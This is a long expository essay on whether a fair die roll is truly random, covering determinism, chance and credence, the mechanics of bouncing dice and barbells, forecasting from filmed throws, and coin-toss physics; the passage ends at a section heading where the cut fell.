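# Is a fair die roll truly random, or only physics we have not modelled?

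## What it means to ask whether a die roll is random

Players throw a die to get a result that nobody can choose, and textbooks use it as their standard example of probability, in which each face of a fair six-sided die has a probability of one-sixth. A die is also an ordinary solid object. Once it leaves the hand, it falls, spins, bounces and comes to rest under the same laws of mechanics as a thrown stone. If those laws already determine where the die will stop, it is unclear what the one-sixth measures, and mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have disagreed about that for more than two centuries.

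### Three questions about one roll

Someone who calls the result of a die roll random may mean that, when the die leaves the hand, nothing about the situation determines which face will come up. They may mean only that nobody can tell at that moment which face it will be. Or they may mean that one-sixth is the right probability for each face, without deciding whether that probability describes the die or the state of mind of the person betting on it. People don't distinguish these meanings in everyday talk, and much of the argument over dice comes from establishing that a roll is random in one sense and assuming that it must be random in the others.

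Whether the situation at release determines which face lands up is a question about determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the exact state of things at one time together fix everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that this requires a world with a complete and sharp state at each moment, laws that hold everywhere and always, and later states that follow logically from an earlier state and the laws. For a die, the most important part of the state is its initial conditions, which are its position, orientation, velocity and spin at release. The state also includes the air, the table and anything else that could affect the die before it stops. Since influences can travel as fast as light, the state that strictly fixes a two-second roll covers a sphere about 600,000 kilometres in radius, which includes the Moon. The Moon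 makes no practical difference to the roll, but determinism is a claim about the whole state, including the parts no one would think of measuring.

A die roll is predictable if some agent, with given measurements and computing power, could say in advance which face will land up, so the answer can depend on the agent's instruments as well as on the die. A process can be determined and still unpredictable. On an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle, the ball obeys Newton's laws exactly, yet two shots at almost the same angle follow very different paths after a few bounces off the obstacle. Computer programs that generate "random" numbers are also deterministic. Their output is called pseudorandom because an observer who doesn't know the inputs cannot tell that a deterministic process produced it.

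An outcome can also be undetermined and still be easy to predict most of the time. The philosopher Antony Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, considers someone who repeatedly rolls two dice and writes down 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. Even if nothing determined how the dice land, a person who always bet on 0 would be right about 35 times in 36.

The mathematics of probability does not settle what the one-sixth describes. The usual axioms, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, require that probabilities are never negative, that the probabilities of all the outcomes together come to one, and that the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other add up. If each face has a probability of one-sixth, then an even number has a probability of three-sixths. But a die with a probability of one-half for the six and one-tenth for every other face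 also satisfies the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three things that the number might be: a measure of how strongly some body of evidence supports an outcome, a person's degree of belief, or a physical feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone thinks or knows. Philosophers call the second a credence, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the third a chance.

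A gambler's bets don't reveal whether they mean a chance in the world or their own credence. *Some Basic Principles About Chance*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a rule that the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle in 1980. Under this rule, a reasonable person who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, takes that chance as their credence. So a gambler who thinks five to one is fair odds for a six bets the same way whether the one-sixth is a chance in the world or only their credence.

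An observed frequency, the share of past throws that gave a certain result, is neither a chance nor a credence. A fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten. After the first throw of a new die, one face has a frequency of one and the other five have a frequency of zero, but nobody would take those for the die's probabilities. Frequencies are evidence about chances, but they can mislead.

People also call a sequence of results random when it looks patternless. Eagle distinguishes this from randomness in the process, because a chancy process can produce a very orderly sequence, such as a fair coin landing heads a hundred times in a row. A single roll has no pattern to inspect, so only the process is in dispute.

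### An eclipse, a die and an atom

NASA's Fred Espenak calculated the path of the solar eclipse of 12 August 2026 more than twelve years in advance. His *Path of the Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12* puts greatest eclipse at 17:45:53.8 Universal Time, at a point in the sea west of Iceland. The calculation left out the mountains and valleys on the edge of the Moon, which, according to the page, could shift the limits of the path by one to three kilometres. The laws and the earlier state fix the event for all practical purposes, and people can calculate it. Two people can still have different credences in the same eclipse, because someone who has read the tables will be almost certain of it, while someone who has never heard of them may think an eclipse on that day far less likely.

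Even eclipses are predictable only to a degree. Espenak explains in *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions* that tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, which makes clock time based on that rotation uneven. As a result, it is uncertain where on the ground the shadow falls for eclipses far in the past or future. Espenak and Meeus discussed this uncertainty when they mapped 11,898 solar eclipses across five thousand years.

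According to classical mechanics, a die's initial conditions and surroundings determine which face lands up. But the thrower controls the release only roughly and the players cannot measure it, so no one at the table can predict the result. Philosophers dispute whether a roll determined in this way can have an objective chance of one-sixth, or whether one-sixth can only be a credence, or degree of belief.

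A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, even a complete description of the atom does not determine when it will decay, so better instruments would not help, and the 0.0004 looks like a chance in the strict sense. One rival to that reading is the version of the theory that the physicist David Bohm constructed in 1952, in which particles always have definite positions and an extra equation determines how they move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Bohm's version gives the same observable predictions as the standard non-relativistic theory, provided that the starting positions have a suitable statistical spread. If Bohm was right, the decay is as determined as the eclipse, but still nobody can predict it. A player cannot predict a die roll either, but the reason may be entirely different.

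### Laplace's imagined intellect

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made the classic case for treating the one-sixth as a matter of ignorance in an 1814 essay, translated into English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902). He holds that every event, however small, follows from the laws of nature as necessarily as the motions of the heavens do. He asks the reader to imagine an intellect that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything, and that can also do the calculations. For this intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

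Laplace's evidence was the success of astronomy. The comet of 1456 had spread terror across Europe as a sign of divine anger. Edmond Halley later recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut refined the date by calculating the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, and the comet came back in 1759. It had become predictable because people knew more about it, not because it had changed. Laplace then made a much broader claim, writing that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance.

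That step is an extrapolation, and the mechanics Laplace relied on does not fully support it. In 2003 the philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow the ball to stay there for ever, or to start sliding at any moment and in any direction. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system, and a real die on a real table is nothing like it. Still, determinism is a further claim about the world that does not simply follow from classical physics. Laplace's picture also mixes determinism with predictability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later mathematical work showed that no intelligence within a world like ours could have enough computing power to predict that world's future. Laplace's intellect is best taken as a vivid way of saying that the future is fixed, whether or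 not anyone could calculate it.

Laplace concluded that probability depends partly on what we know and partly on what we do not. Suppose one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls, the other two hold only white, and somebody is about to draw from C. A person who does not know which urn holds the black balls gives a probability of one-third to drawing black. This rises to one-half when the person learns that A holds white balls, and to certainty when they learn that B does too, although the contents of C have not changed. Laplace treats the die the same way. We are equally undecided among six cases, and one of them is an ace, so the probability of an ace is one-sixth. With two dice there are thirty-six such cases, so the probability of two aces is 1/36. The intellect Laplace imagined would not need either probability, since it would already know how the dice would land.

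Laplace's account depends on picking the right cases. He discusses the mathematician d'Alembert, who calculated the probability of at least one head in two tosses of a coin. D'Alembert counted three possibilities (heads on the first toss, tails then heads, tails twice) and got two-thirds. Laplace's answer is three-quarters, because heads on the first toss is twice as probable as either of the others. But if "equally possible" just means "equally probable", the definition is circular, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the main objections to Laplace's account. Someone who knew nothing about a die could likewise divide the outcomes into "six" and "not six", feel equally undecided between them, and give the six a probability of one-half. Knowledge about the die, above all that it is symmetrical, rules this out. Laplace accepted that such knowledge counts, and wrote that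 a surplus of heads should lead us to suspect some hidden cause in the make-up of the coin, so even on his account ignorance alone does not produce the one-sixth.

### Poincaré on small causes

Nearly a century later, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1908) started from the same determinism in *Chance*. He wrote that we would lose every game of chance against a mind that knew all the laws and had unlimited powers. But he thought that chance had to be "something more than the name we give to our ignorance". A physicist who has not yet discovered the law of a new phenomenon does not call it a matter of chance. And the manager of a life insurance company pays reliable dividends without knowing when each customer will die. These dividends do not depend on the manager's ignorance, because the company would still pay them if an indiscreet doctor revealed the dates after the policies were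 signed.

The insurance example shows that something outside our heads makes probabilities useful, but a follower of Laplace can reply that the dividends depend on how many customers die each year. That is a frequency in a large group, and it does not follow that any one customer has a chance of dying that is independent of what people know. The example leaves open what a probability means for one person or one roll.

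Poincaré wrote that when "a very small cause which escapes our notice determines a considerable effect", we put the effect down to chance. A cone balanced on its point will certainly fall, but a breath of air or the slightest flaw in its shape decides the direction. We never know a starting situation exactly. Often this does no harm, as with eclipses, because a nearly correct starting point gives a nearly correct forecast. In other systems, small differences at the start grow into large ones later, which is now called sensitive dependence. Poincaré's example was the weather, where a tenth of a degree at one spot could decide which district a cyclone strikes.

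Poincaré also showed how quickly the growth can happen. If each collision between gas molecules multiplies a small deviation in a molecule's path by a large number *A*, then after *n* collisions the deviation has grown by a factor of *A*ⁿ. If *A* were only 10, an error of a millionth of a degree would become a whole degree after six collisions, and forecasting one collision further would require measuring the starting conditions ten times more finely. By contrast, in his figures for the minor planets, a difference of a thousandth of a second of arc in daily motion takes about ten thousand years to add up to one degree.

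The path of Laplace's molecule of air may be just as determined as a planet's, and the difference may still lie in our ignorance, but that ignorance is much harder to remove for the molecule. A fairly rough measurement is enough to predict a planet's path for centuries, while predicting the molecule's path soon requires more precision than any instrument could deliver. A die that tumbles and bounces lies somewhere between the two, and finding out exactly where takes mechanics and experiment.

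### Where "aleatoric" comes from

Engineers and statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when they attribute it to randomness in the process itself, and epistemic when they attribute it to missing knowledge. "Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, which TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, part of an engineering textbook, translates as the rolling of dice. An appendix to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives coins and dice as the clearest illustration of aleatoric uncertainty, saying that even when they are fair and fairly thrown, each result is "inherently random, and not reducible by further study". Laplace would have classed uncertainty about the same roll as epistemic.

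A more cautious definition comes from structural engineering. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends on the modeller's situation. The same roll could be aleatory for a family playing a board game and epistemic for a laboratory with a fast camera, and both labels would be correct. The National Academies' wording describes the die itself, while Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's is much closer to predictability, and writers who use the two terms do not always say which meaning they intend. In machine learning, ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* found that popular definitions contradict one another.

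Much depends on what counts as "further study". Precisely measuring a die's position, orientation, velocity and spin as it leaves the hand might help predict that throw, but another ten thousand throws of a die already known to be fair would not help predict the next one.

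## One throw of a die as a problem in mechanics

Classical mechanics describes a throw from the moment of release until the die lies still. The flight is easy to calculate, and most of the difficulty in predicting the motion begins when the die hits the table.

### From the hand to rest

In the air, gravity pulls the centre of the die along a parabola. A uniform cube resists turning equally about every axis through its centre, so it spins steadily about one fixed axis. In Inside Science's *Dice Rolls are Not Completely Random* (2012), Tomasz Kapitaniak, who studies mechanical systems at the Technical University of Lodz, says that air resistance can be neglected. If so, the orientation at touchdown depends only on the orientation at release, the spin and the time in the air. A die that spins ten times a second for 0.3 seconds makes three full turns, so a 1 per cent error in measuring its spin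 makes the predicted orientation wrong by about 11 degrees. The error doubles if the flight lasts twice as long.

Usually a corner or an edge touches the table first, and the table's push there changes both the speed of the die's centre and its spin. The size of the change depends on the die's orientation at impact. In some orientations, a tiny turn also decides which corner hits first. *Predicting a die throw* (2012), a press release from the American Institute of Physics, links randomness in mechanical systems to this kind of sudden break in the motion. It quotes Marcin Kapitaniak, then a doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, who found a bouncing die harder to predict than one that lands on a soft surface.

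The die also loses energy with each bounce. To roll onto the next face, its centre has to rise over an edge. The centre of a die 1.5 centimetres across is 0.75 centimetres above the table when the die lies flat and 1.06 centimetres above it when balanced on an edge, so the lift is about 0.3 centimetres. A die that falls from 30 centimetres starts with roughly a hundred times the energy it needs for this lift. Once it has lost 99 per cent of that starting energy, the face underneath can no longer change. The last tip may come sooner, since the die can lose its remaining energy by sliding or rattling.

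For *Energy Dissipation Modulates Sensitivity to Corner Advantage in Weighted Dice*, Kinney, Boyce and colleagues (2026) filmed this process at 240 frames a second. They used two kinds of balanced die, one with no added weight and one with equal weights in all eight corners, and analysed 116 rolls of each. In most rolls the upper face changed about 10 to 25 times a second. The heavier dice usually came to rest in 0.5 to 1 second, while the lighter ones more often took 1 to 1.5 seconds. The dice tumbled past obstacles and down a felt-covered ramp, so a throw from the hand may give different figures.

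The same researchers also built a much simpler model in which the die jumps between its six faces as it loses energy. At each step, the model picks a neighbouring face at random, and the die moves to it if enough energy remains. Once the die has too little energy to tip again, it stays on its current face. The random choice replaces a description of the collisions, so the model cannot show whether real collisions involve any randomness.

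If classical mechanics is exactly true, the result is fixed at release, long before the die runs out of energy. To predict the result at release, an observer has to calculate every bounce still to come. Halfway through the roll there are fewer bounces left to calculate, and after the last tip the observer can see the result just by looking.

### Nagler and Richter's barbell

Twelve numbers describe a die's motion at release, three each for its position, orientation, velocity and spin. Nagler and Richter (2008) simplified the problem in *How random is dice tossing?* by replacing the die with a barbell that has two marked masses at its tips and only two possible final positions.

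*Random Basin in Dice Roll* (Sato and Matsunaga, 2015) sets out the equations for the barbell, a weightless rod of length 1 with a mass at each end. The barbell moves in a vertical plane above a flat floor, without air resistance or sideways friction. When it finally lies flat, the first mass is either to the left or to the right of the second, and these are the two outcomes.

Between bounces, the barbell falls freely and its spin stays constant. With two equal masses, and in units that make the total mass and the strength of gravity both equal to 1, its energy is

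*E* = ½*v*² + ⅛*ω*² + *h*

where *v* is the vertical speed of the centre, *ω* is the spin in radians per unit of time, and *h* is the height of the centre. This energy stays the same during flight.

A bounce happens when one of the masses reaches the floor. If it strikes at speed *u*, it leaves at speed (1 − *f*)*u*, where *f* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the floor deadens the impact. The tilt of the rod doesn't change at that instant, but the spin does, because the floor pushes on only one end. For equal masses, the spin changes by

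(2 − *f*) × *u* × 2 cos *θ* / (1 + cos² *θ*)

where *θ* is the angle between the rod and the floor. An upright rod gets no extra spin from a bounce, and a nearly flat one gets the most.

The barbell then flies until the next bounce, and the calculation repeats. The calculation can stop as soon as *E* drops below 0.5, the energy of a barbell standing motionless on one end. With less energy, the barbell cannot swing over to the other side, so the outcome is final even if the barbell is still moving.

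A bounce can magnify a small difference in tilt. If a barbell with *f* = 0.05 falls without spinning and strikes the floor at speed 1, with its rod tilted 10 degrees from upright, the bounce sets it spinning at 0.66 radians per unit of time. If the rod were tilted 9 degrees, the spin would be 0.60. By the time the first barbell touches the floor again, about 2.2 units of time later, the one-degree difference has grown to almost nine degrees. Poincaré described the same kind of multiplication for colliding gas molecules. For the barbell, the factor varies from one bounce to the next, and a rod that lands nearly flat hardly magnifies the difference.

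### Basins on smooth and shredded maps

Sato and Matsunaga always released the barbell at a height of 0.6 with no vertical speed. Only the tilt and the spin varied, so they could draw every possible throw as a point on a flat map. They coloured a point white if the throw led to one outcome and black if it led to the other. Each colour shows the basin of one outcome, which is the set of all initial conditions that lead to it.

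The maps depend strongly on the floor. At *f* = 0.9, where the floor almost stops the mass that hits it, the boundaries between white and black are mostly smooth. A throw from the middle of a white area has the same outcome even if its tilt or spin changes slightly. At *f* = 0.01, white and black are finely mixed over nearly the whole map, and almost every white point has black points very close to it.

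The difference comes from the number of bounces. At *f* = 0.01, the striking mass keeps 99 per cent of its speed, and a bounce removes at most 2 per cent of the barbell's energy. A barbell that starts with ten times the tipping energy therefore needs more than a hundred bounces to fall below it, and small differences can grow at many of them. At *f* = 0.9, one bounce removes 99 per cent of the part of the energy that depends on the speed of impact, so the outcome is often final after very few bounces.

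In *How Chaotic (or Random) Is the Dice Throw?* (2011), Strzalko, Grabski and colleagues report that a coin on a realistic floor usually bounces fewer than ten times, and that a die thrown from a hand or cup also bounces only a few times. The most finely divided maps from starting conditions to outcomes therefore describe an ordinary roll poorly. Nagler and Richter concluded that the barbell, their simplified model of a die, is pseudorandom even under conditions where it appears to be truly random. How hard the barbell is to predict depends on where it starts and how much energy it loses in each bounce.

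### Measurement error and the uncertain fraction

Suppose somebody measures the tilt and spin at release with an error of size *e*. If every start within that distance of the measured one leads to the same outcome, the measurement is good enough to predict the throw. If some of them lead to the other outcome, it isn't. The fraction of starts that remain uncertain, *g*(*e*), follows a simple rule when *e* is small:

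*g*(*e*) ~ *e*ᵃ

The number *a*, called the uncertainty exponent, equals the number of dimensions of the map minus the dimension of the boundary between the basins. A smooth curve on a two-dimensional map has dimension 1, so *a* = 2 − 1 = 1. A fractal boundary, which shows more detail however closely one looks, can have a dimension between 1 and 2, which makes *a* less than 1.

At *a* = 1, measuring ten times more finely cuts the uncertain fraction tenfold. At *a* = 0.1, the boundary has dimension 1.9, and the same improvement cuts the fraction only by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26. A tenfold cut would require measuring ten billion times more finely, because (10¹⁰)^0.1 = 10. At *a* = 0, measuring more finely doesn't reduce the uncertain fraction. Sato and Matsunaga regard this sensitivity of the final outcome as a stronger kind of uncertainty than the sensitivity of a single chaotic path.

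Prediction can also be hopeless in practice when the boundaries are smooth. Suppose the outcome depends only on the tilt at release, and the map consists of alternating white and black stripes with straight edges, each one degree wide. With a measurement error of 0.01 degrees, only the 2 per cent of starts closest to an edge are uncertain. With an error of 0.1 degrees, 20 per cent are uncertain, and with an error of half a degree or more, every start is. Tenfold better precision makes the uncertain share ten times smaller only once the error is below half a degree.

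Real dice are probably more like the stripes. In *Randomness of the tossed coin*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Kapitaniak (2012) wrote that the boundaries between a coin's outcomes are smooth and become fractal only in the limit of infinitely many bounces, and that his group had found similar results for dice. If he is right, an exponent below 1 can describe a real die only over a certain range of measurement errors, and the boundaries would look smooth with fine enough measurement.

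An observer who knew the die's initial conditions would still need to know the table. Sato and Matsunaga also threw the barbell onto uneven floors, where each bounce had an *f* of either 0.05 or 0.4, picked at random. On average, outcomes on these floors were almost exactly as hard to predict as on a uniform floor with the same mean *f*, but individual floors could differ a great deal. Of twenty floors with a mean *f* of 0.295, the most predictable gave a map that closely resembled that of a uniform floor with *f* = 0.4. Its first few bounces all happened to have the larger *f*, so the barbell lost most of its energy early.

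### A die in three dimensions

Marcin Kapitaniak and his co-authors later modelled a whole die in three dimensions, with gravity, air resistance and friction. Inside Science reports that they compared the model with films of real throws at 1,500 frames a second. The die's initial position mattered most. Friction also mattered, because a die tumbles more on a table where it cannot slide easily, which makes it harder to predict. The films showed that a bounce often left the upper face unchanged, so counting bounces overstates how well a roll mixes the faces.

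The group found that a die is most likely to land on the face that was lowest when the throw began. A die thrown with the 1 on top and the 6 underneath is therefore most likely to show a 1 again. The advantage, which Inside Science describes as slight, depends on the energy of the throw. A die that is barely nudged stays on the same face, while for one that spins fast and bounces many times, the probability of each face should be close to one-sixth. According to Strzalko and colleagues, the probabilities become equal only at spins and numbers of bounces that a computer can simulate but a hand or a cup cannot produce.

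Even with this bias, the faces come up equally often over a long game if each is equally often lowest at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that the face lowest at the start has a probability of 0.20 of ending up lowest, and that each of the other five has 0.16. The overall probability for any face is then one-sixth of 0.20 plus five-sixths of 0.16, which is one-sixth. The bias helps only someone who knows how the die was lying before the throw. That person can reasonably have a credence above one-sixth for one face while the other players keep theirs at one-sixth.

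### What "predictable" and "fair by dynamics" mean

Strzalko and colleagues call a die throw predictable if almost every initial condition lies in a region where all conditions lead to the same face. We can then predict the result from a measurement whose whole range of error fits inside that region. They call a throw fair by dynamics if the initial conditions around any given one, however small the range considered, lead to all six faces in equal shares. With such a die, even an infinitely small measurement error would leave all six faces equally probable.

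From their simulations, they concluded that a die throw is predictable and isn't fair by dynamics. The first conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because the definition requires only that some error greater than zero is small enough. According to the paper, the error must usually be "very small". A die would count as predictable even if a forecast required measuring its tilt to a trillionth of a degree, which nobody could do. The definition doesn't refer to an observer, so it doesn't limit the instruments or computing power a forecast may need. Marcin Kapitaniak said in the press release that the throw is predictable in theory, but that predicting it requires so much accuracy that in practice it approximates a random process.

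A die that is predictable in this sense cannot be fair by dynamics, because an initial condition surrounded by others that give the same face has no other faces nearby. This applies even to a perfectly made die that shows each face equally often. Sato and Matsunaga use a weaker definition of fairness, which requires only that the basins have the same total size. A barbell with equal masses meets this definition because every throw has a mirror image with the opposite outcome, and it can still be predictable to somebody with good enough instruments. Sato and Matsunaga attribute the randomness of dice to the gap between the precision a throw requires and the precision people can achieve.

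### Filming a die as if it were weather

These calculations don't show how far ahead someone could forecast a real die by watching it. In *Predictability in dice motion*, Dimitriadis, Koutsoyiannis and Tzouka (2016) tested this without using the equations of mechanics. They painted each side of a small die a different colour and released it inside a white box with 30-centimetre edges. In 71 of their 123 throws they only dropped the die, and in the other 52 they also gave it some spin. They filmed it from above at 120 frames a second and estimated its orientation from how much of each colour was visible. Blur and low resolution left about 30 per cent of the die's visible area without an assigned colour.

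They then tried to forecast the orientation a short time ahead. One model used a weighted combination of the current frame and the previous twenty. Another searched all the recorded throws for moments that resembled the last 15 frames, and averaged what had happened next. The researchers compared both with two simple forecasts, one that always gave the average orientation and one that repeated the current orientation. Their score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always giving the average. A score of 0.5 means half the squared error of the average forecast.

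The weighted model did best for the die, scoring about 0.5 or more when predicting up to roughly 0.1 seconds ahead. The search for similar moments did worse than assuming the die would stay as it was. The researchers also applied the models to seven recordings of rainfall and five of wind speed.

| Process | Good forecasts up to about | Better than the average up to about |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation of the die | 0.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
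| Rainfall intensity | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Wind speed | 1 hour | 4 hours |

At the rates Kinney and colleagues filmed, the upper face would change one to three times in 0.1 seconds, so the window is short even compared with a single roll. It partly reflects a fairly slow camera and models that contain no physics, so sharper films and a mechanical model might allow forecasts further ahead. The experiment also tested forecasts of the die's orientation at a particular moment, whereas a gambler wants to know only the final face.

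Dimitriadis and colleagues concluded that dice are like rain and wind, predictable over short periods and unpredictable over long ones, except that dice become unpredictable much faster. The comparison works well in the middle of a roll but fails towards the end because the die, unlike the weather, comes to a stop. Dimitriadis, Tzouka and Koutsoyiannis showed in slides from an earlier talk, *Windows of predictability in dice motion*, that the forecasting error falls as the die loses energy. Once the die has tipped over for the last time, its final face is easy to forecast however far ahead one looks.

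### Is "deterministic or random" a false choice?

The hydrologist Demetris Koutsoyiannis, one of the researchers behind the filmed throws, had already made a broader argument in *A random walk on water* (2010). He objects to classifying some natural processes, such as the movement of planets, as deterministic and others, such as the movement of dice, as random. Planets and dice obey the same physical laws. He also points out that Laplace, perhaps the most famous believer in determinism, was one of the founders of probability theory.

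To show that the two can go together, he invented a simple model of a piece of land. Each year, 250 millimetres of water soaks into the soil, and plants return some of it to the air. Vegetation spreads when the soil is wet and shrinks when it is dry, and more vegetation uses more water. Two short equations with no random element describe this. If plants cover exactly a quarter of the land and the soil water is at its normal level, nothing changes. From a slightly different start, the water and the vegetation rise and fall for as long as the calculation runs. The equations give exact values for year 100, but the system is chaotic, and he argues that in such systems even the tiniest uncertainty about the start can make the state unpredictable after a certain time.

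Koutsoyiannis therefore proposes defining "random" as unpredictable. A process can then be random even when people understand it completely, and whether predictability or randomness dominates depends on how far ahead one looks and how precise the forecast has to be. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite an estimate that the Earth's position in its orbit becomes unpredictable, at a given level of precision, after 35 to 50 million years. A die becomes unpredictable in a similar way within a second or two.

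The proposal gives a good answer to whether anybody can predict a roll. It replaces yes or no with a period of time and a degree of precision, and the barbell, the three-dimensional model and the filmed throws all support it. It also shows that a roll can be both determined and unpredictable, so "deterministic or random" is a false choice if "random" means unpredictable.

Whether the situation at release determines the result is a separate question. If "random" means undetermined, the choice between randomness and unmodelled physics is real, because the laws and the exact state either fix the face or they don't. Koutsoyiannis suggests that determinism could be identified with predictability, but we would then lack the words to ask the question. A die roll and the decay of a radium atom would both be called random, even if only the decay is undetermined. He also calls uncertainty "an intrinsic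 property of nature", which is a stronger claim than saying that a particular method can't predict an outcome. The model of the land supports only the weaker claim, because its future is uncertain only to somebody who doesn't know its starting state exactly.

Dimitriadis and colleagues extend the argument to aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, which they suggest may be another false choice. They write that a die's uncertainty can be both, since in principle we could know the initial conditions and the equations perfectly, but in practice we do not. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition already allows for this while keeping the distinction, because whether an uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends on the modeller's situation.

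The proposal leaves open what the probability of one-sixth describes. Koutsoyiannis measures uncertainty with probabilities that follow Kolmogorov's axioms, but those axioms also allow other values for each face. A die can be unpredictable even if its six faces are not equally probable, and the equations for a single throw give one definite face, not a probability. Deriving one-sixth from the mechanics requires considering many throws and how their initial conditions vary.

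## Tossed coins and why determined motion gives stable frequencies

A die tumbles in three dimensions and bounces, so calculating the results of many throws takes a computer. A coin that someone tosses and catches has only two outcomes and never bounces. A few lines of school mechanics describe its flight and show how it can land heads about half the time even though physics determines the result of each toss.

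### Keller's strips of heads and tails

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller studied a coin of zero thickness that turns end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. George (2019), in *How does a coin toss*, works through the mechanics. The coin leaves the hand heads up with upward speed *u* and spin *ω*, and the hand catches it at the height where it started. Gravity reduces the upward speed at a rate *g*, about 9.81 metres per second every second. The coin therefore rises for a time *u*/*g*, falls for just as long, and spends 2*u*/*g* in the air. Meanwhile it turns through an angle of *ω* × 2*u*/*g*. A full turn is 2π, so the number of turns is

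*N* = *ωu* / (π*g*)

The coin shows heads if *N* is within a quarter of a turn of a whole number, and tails otherwise. The result therefore changes at *N* = ¼, ¾, 1¼ and so on, which happens along the curves

*ω* = (*k* + ½) × π*g* / (2*u*), with *k* = 0, 1, 2, …

On a plot of spin against launch speed, these curves separate alternating strips of heads and tails, which are the coin's basins. Each strip covers a range of spins π*g*/(2*u*) wide at a given launch speed *u*, and a range of speeds π*g*/(2*ω*) wide at a given spin *ω*, so the strips get narrower as either speed or spin increases.

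A coin that leaves the hand at 2.4 metres per second, spinning 38 times a second, stays in the air for 0.49 seconds, close to the half-second that *Can one hear the fate of a coin* gives for a typical toss. It makes 18.6 turns and shows tails. Half a turn more or less crosses a whole strip and flips the result. That requires changing the spin by about one turn per second, or 2.7 per cent. This toss lies near the edge of its strip, so 0.9 per cent more spin, or an extra 2.1 centimetres per second of launch speed, would give heads. George found that his own tosses left the hand at nearer 4 metres per second. At that speed and the same spin, a coin makes 31 turns, and a 1.6 per cent change in spin flips the result.

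A slow toss is much easier to control. At 1 metre per second, any spin between about 1.2 and 3.7 turns per second gives tails, and with less spin the coin doesn't turn over.

Keller's coin isn't chaotic, because a small error in the spin makes the error in the final angle grow only in proportion to the time in the air. Errors in the motion of a bouncing barbell, by contrast, can multiply at each impact. Kapitaniak concluded that bounces are essential for randomness in a coin toss, but this concerns predicting a single toss. The frequency of heads over many tosses can settle near one half without any bounces.

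### Why the exact spread of launches hardly matters

Nobody repeats a toss exactly, so a person's launches are scattered over an area of the map. If the strips are narrow, that area covers several of them. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) explains Keller's central result, that his coin becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin. In that limit, heads and tails take up equal shares of any patch of the map, however small.

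Small differences between real tosses are enough to bring the coin close to this limit. Suppose the number of turns follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of a turn, so about two-thirds of tosses fall within a tenth of a turn of the average. If the average lies in the middle of a heads strip, the coin shows heads about 99 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a turn, the share of heads lies between 31 and 69 per cent, depending on the average. With a standard deviation of half a turn, the share lies between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, whatever the average is. For the coin that makes 18.6 turns, half a turn is less than 3 per cent of the total, and few people could toss more consistently than that without practice.

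Mathematicians call this kind of argument the method of arbitrary functions, because the function that describes the launches can be almost anything. According to *Poincaré's Odds* (2012), the German scholar Johannes von Kries laid its foundations at least ten years before Poincaré took it up. Poincaré's main example was a spinning wheel with alternating red and black arcs of equal size. An unknown mixture of the spinner's habits and friction makes the wheel more likely to stop in some places than in others. *Less is Different* (2011) gives his theorem that the probability of red approaches one half as the number of arcs grows, provided the slope of the probability density for the stopping point never exceeds some number *M*, however large.

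The proof compares each red arc with the black arc beside it. Let the position around the wheel run from 0 to 1, and let there be *n* arcs. Each is 1/*n* wide, so the density can change by at most *M*/*n* between a point in the red arc and the matching point in the black one. The probabilities of the two arcs then differ by at most *M*/*n*². There are *n*/2 such pairs, so red and black differ in total by at most *M*/(2*n*). For example, suppose a badly biased wheel has a density that is twice the average at one spot and falls steadily to zero on the opposite side. The density then has slope *M* = 4, so with 36 arcs, red and black differ by at most 0.056, and the probability of red lies between 0.47 and 0.53.

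Because a real wheel has a fixed number of arcs, the mathematician Eberhard Hopf kept that number constant and let the wheel spin faster. As the wheel spins faster, the range of starting speeds that leads to any one arc gets narrower, as do the strips on Keller's map.

The method can also produce unequal probabilities. Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, considers a die whose centre of gravity is off-centre. Its possible launches divide into six regions, one for each face. If these regions are well mixed, then any smooth spread of launches over a modest patch gives each face a probability equal to its region's share of the patch. We could therefore, in principle, calculate a loaded die's odds from mechanics, although Shen expects a rigorous proof to be difficult. In ordinary throws of a fair die the mixing is incomplete, which slightly favours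 the face that started lowest.

An object's shape alone doesn't fix these shares. Mahadevan and Yong asked how thick a coin must be to land on its edge one time in three. In an anecdote they repeat, the mathematician John von Neumann immediately answered that the thickness should be 0.354 of the diameter. That is correct if every orientation in space is equally probable. But a coin that spins end over end passes through only a circle of orientations, which raises the answer to about 0.577. Mahadevan and Yong's experiments with thick, vigorously spun coins agreed with 0.577.

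### A machine that removes the spread

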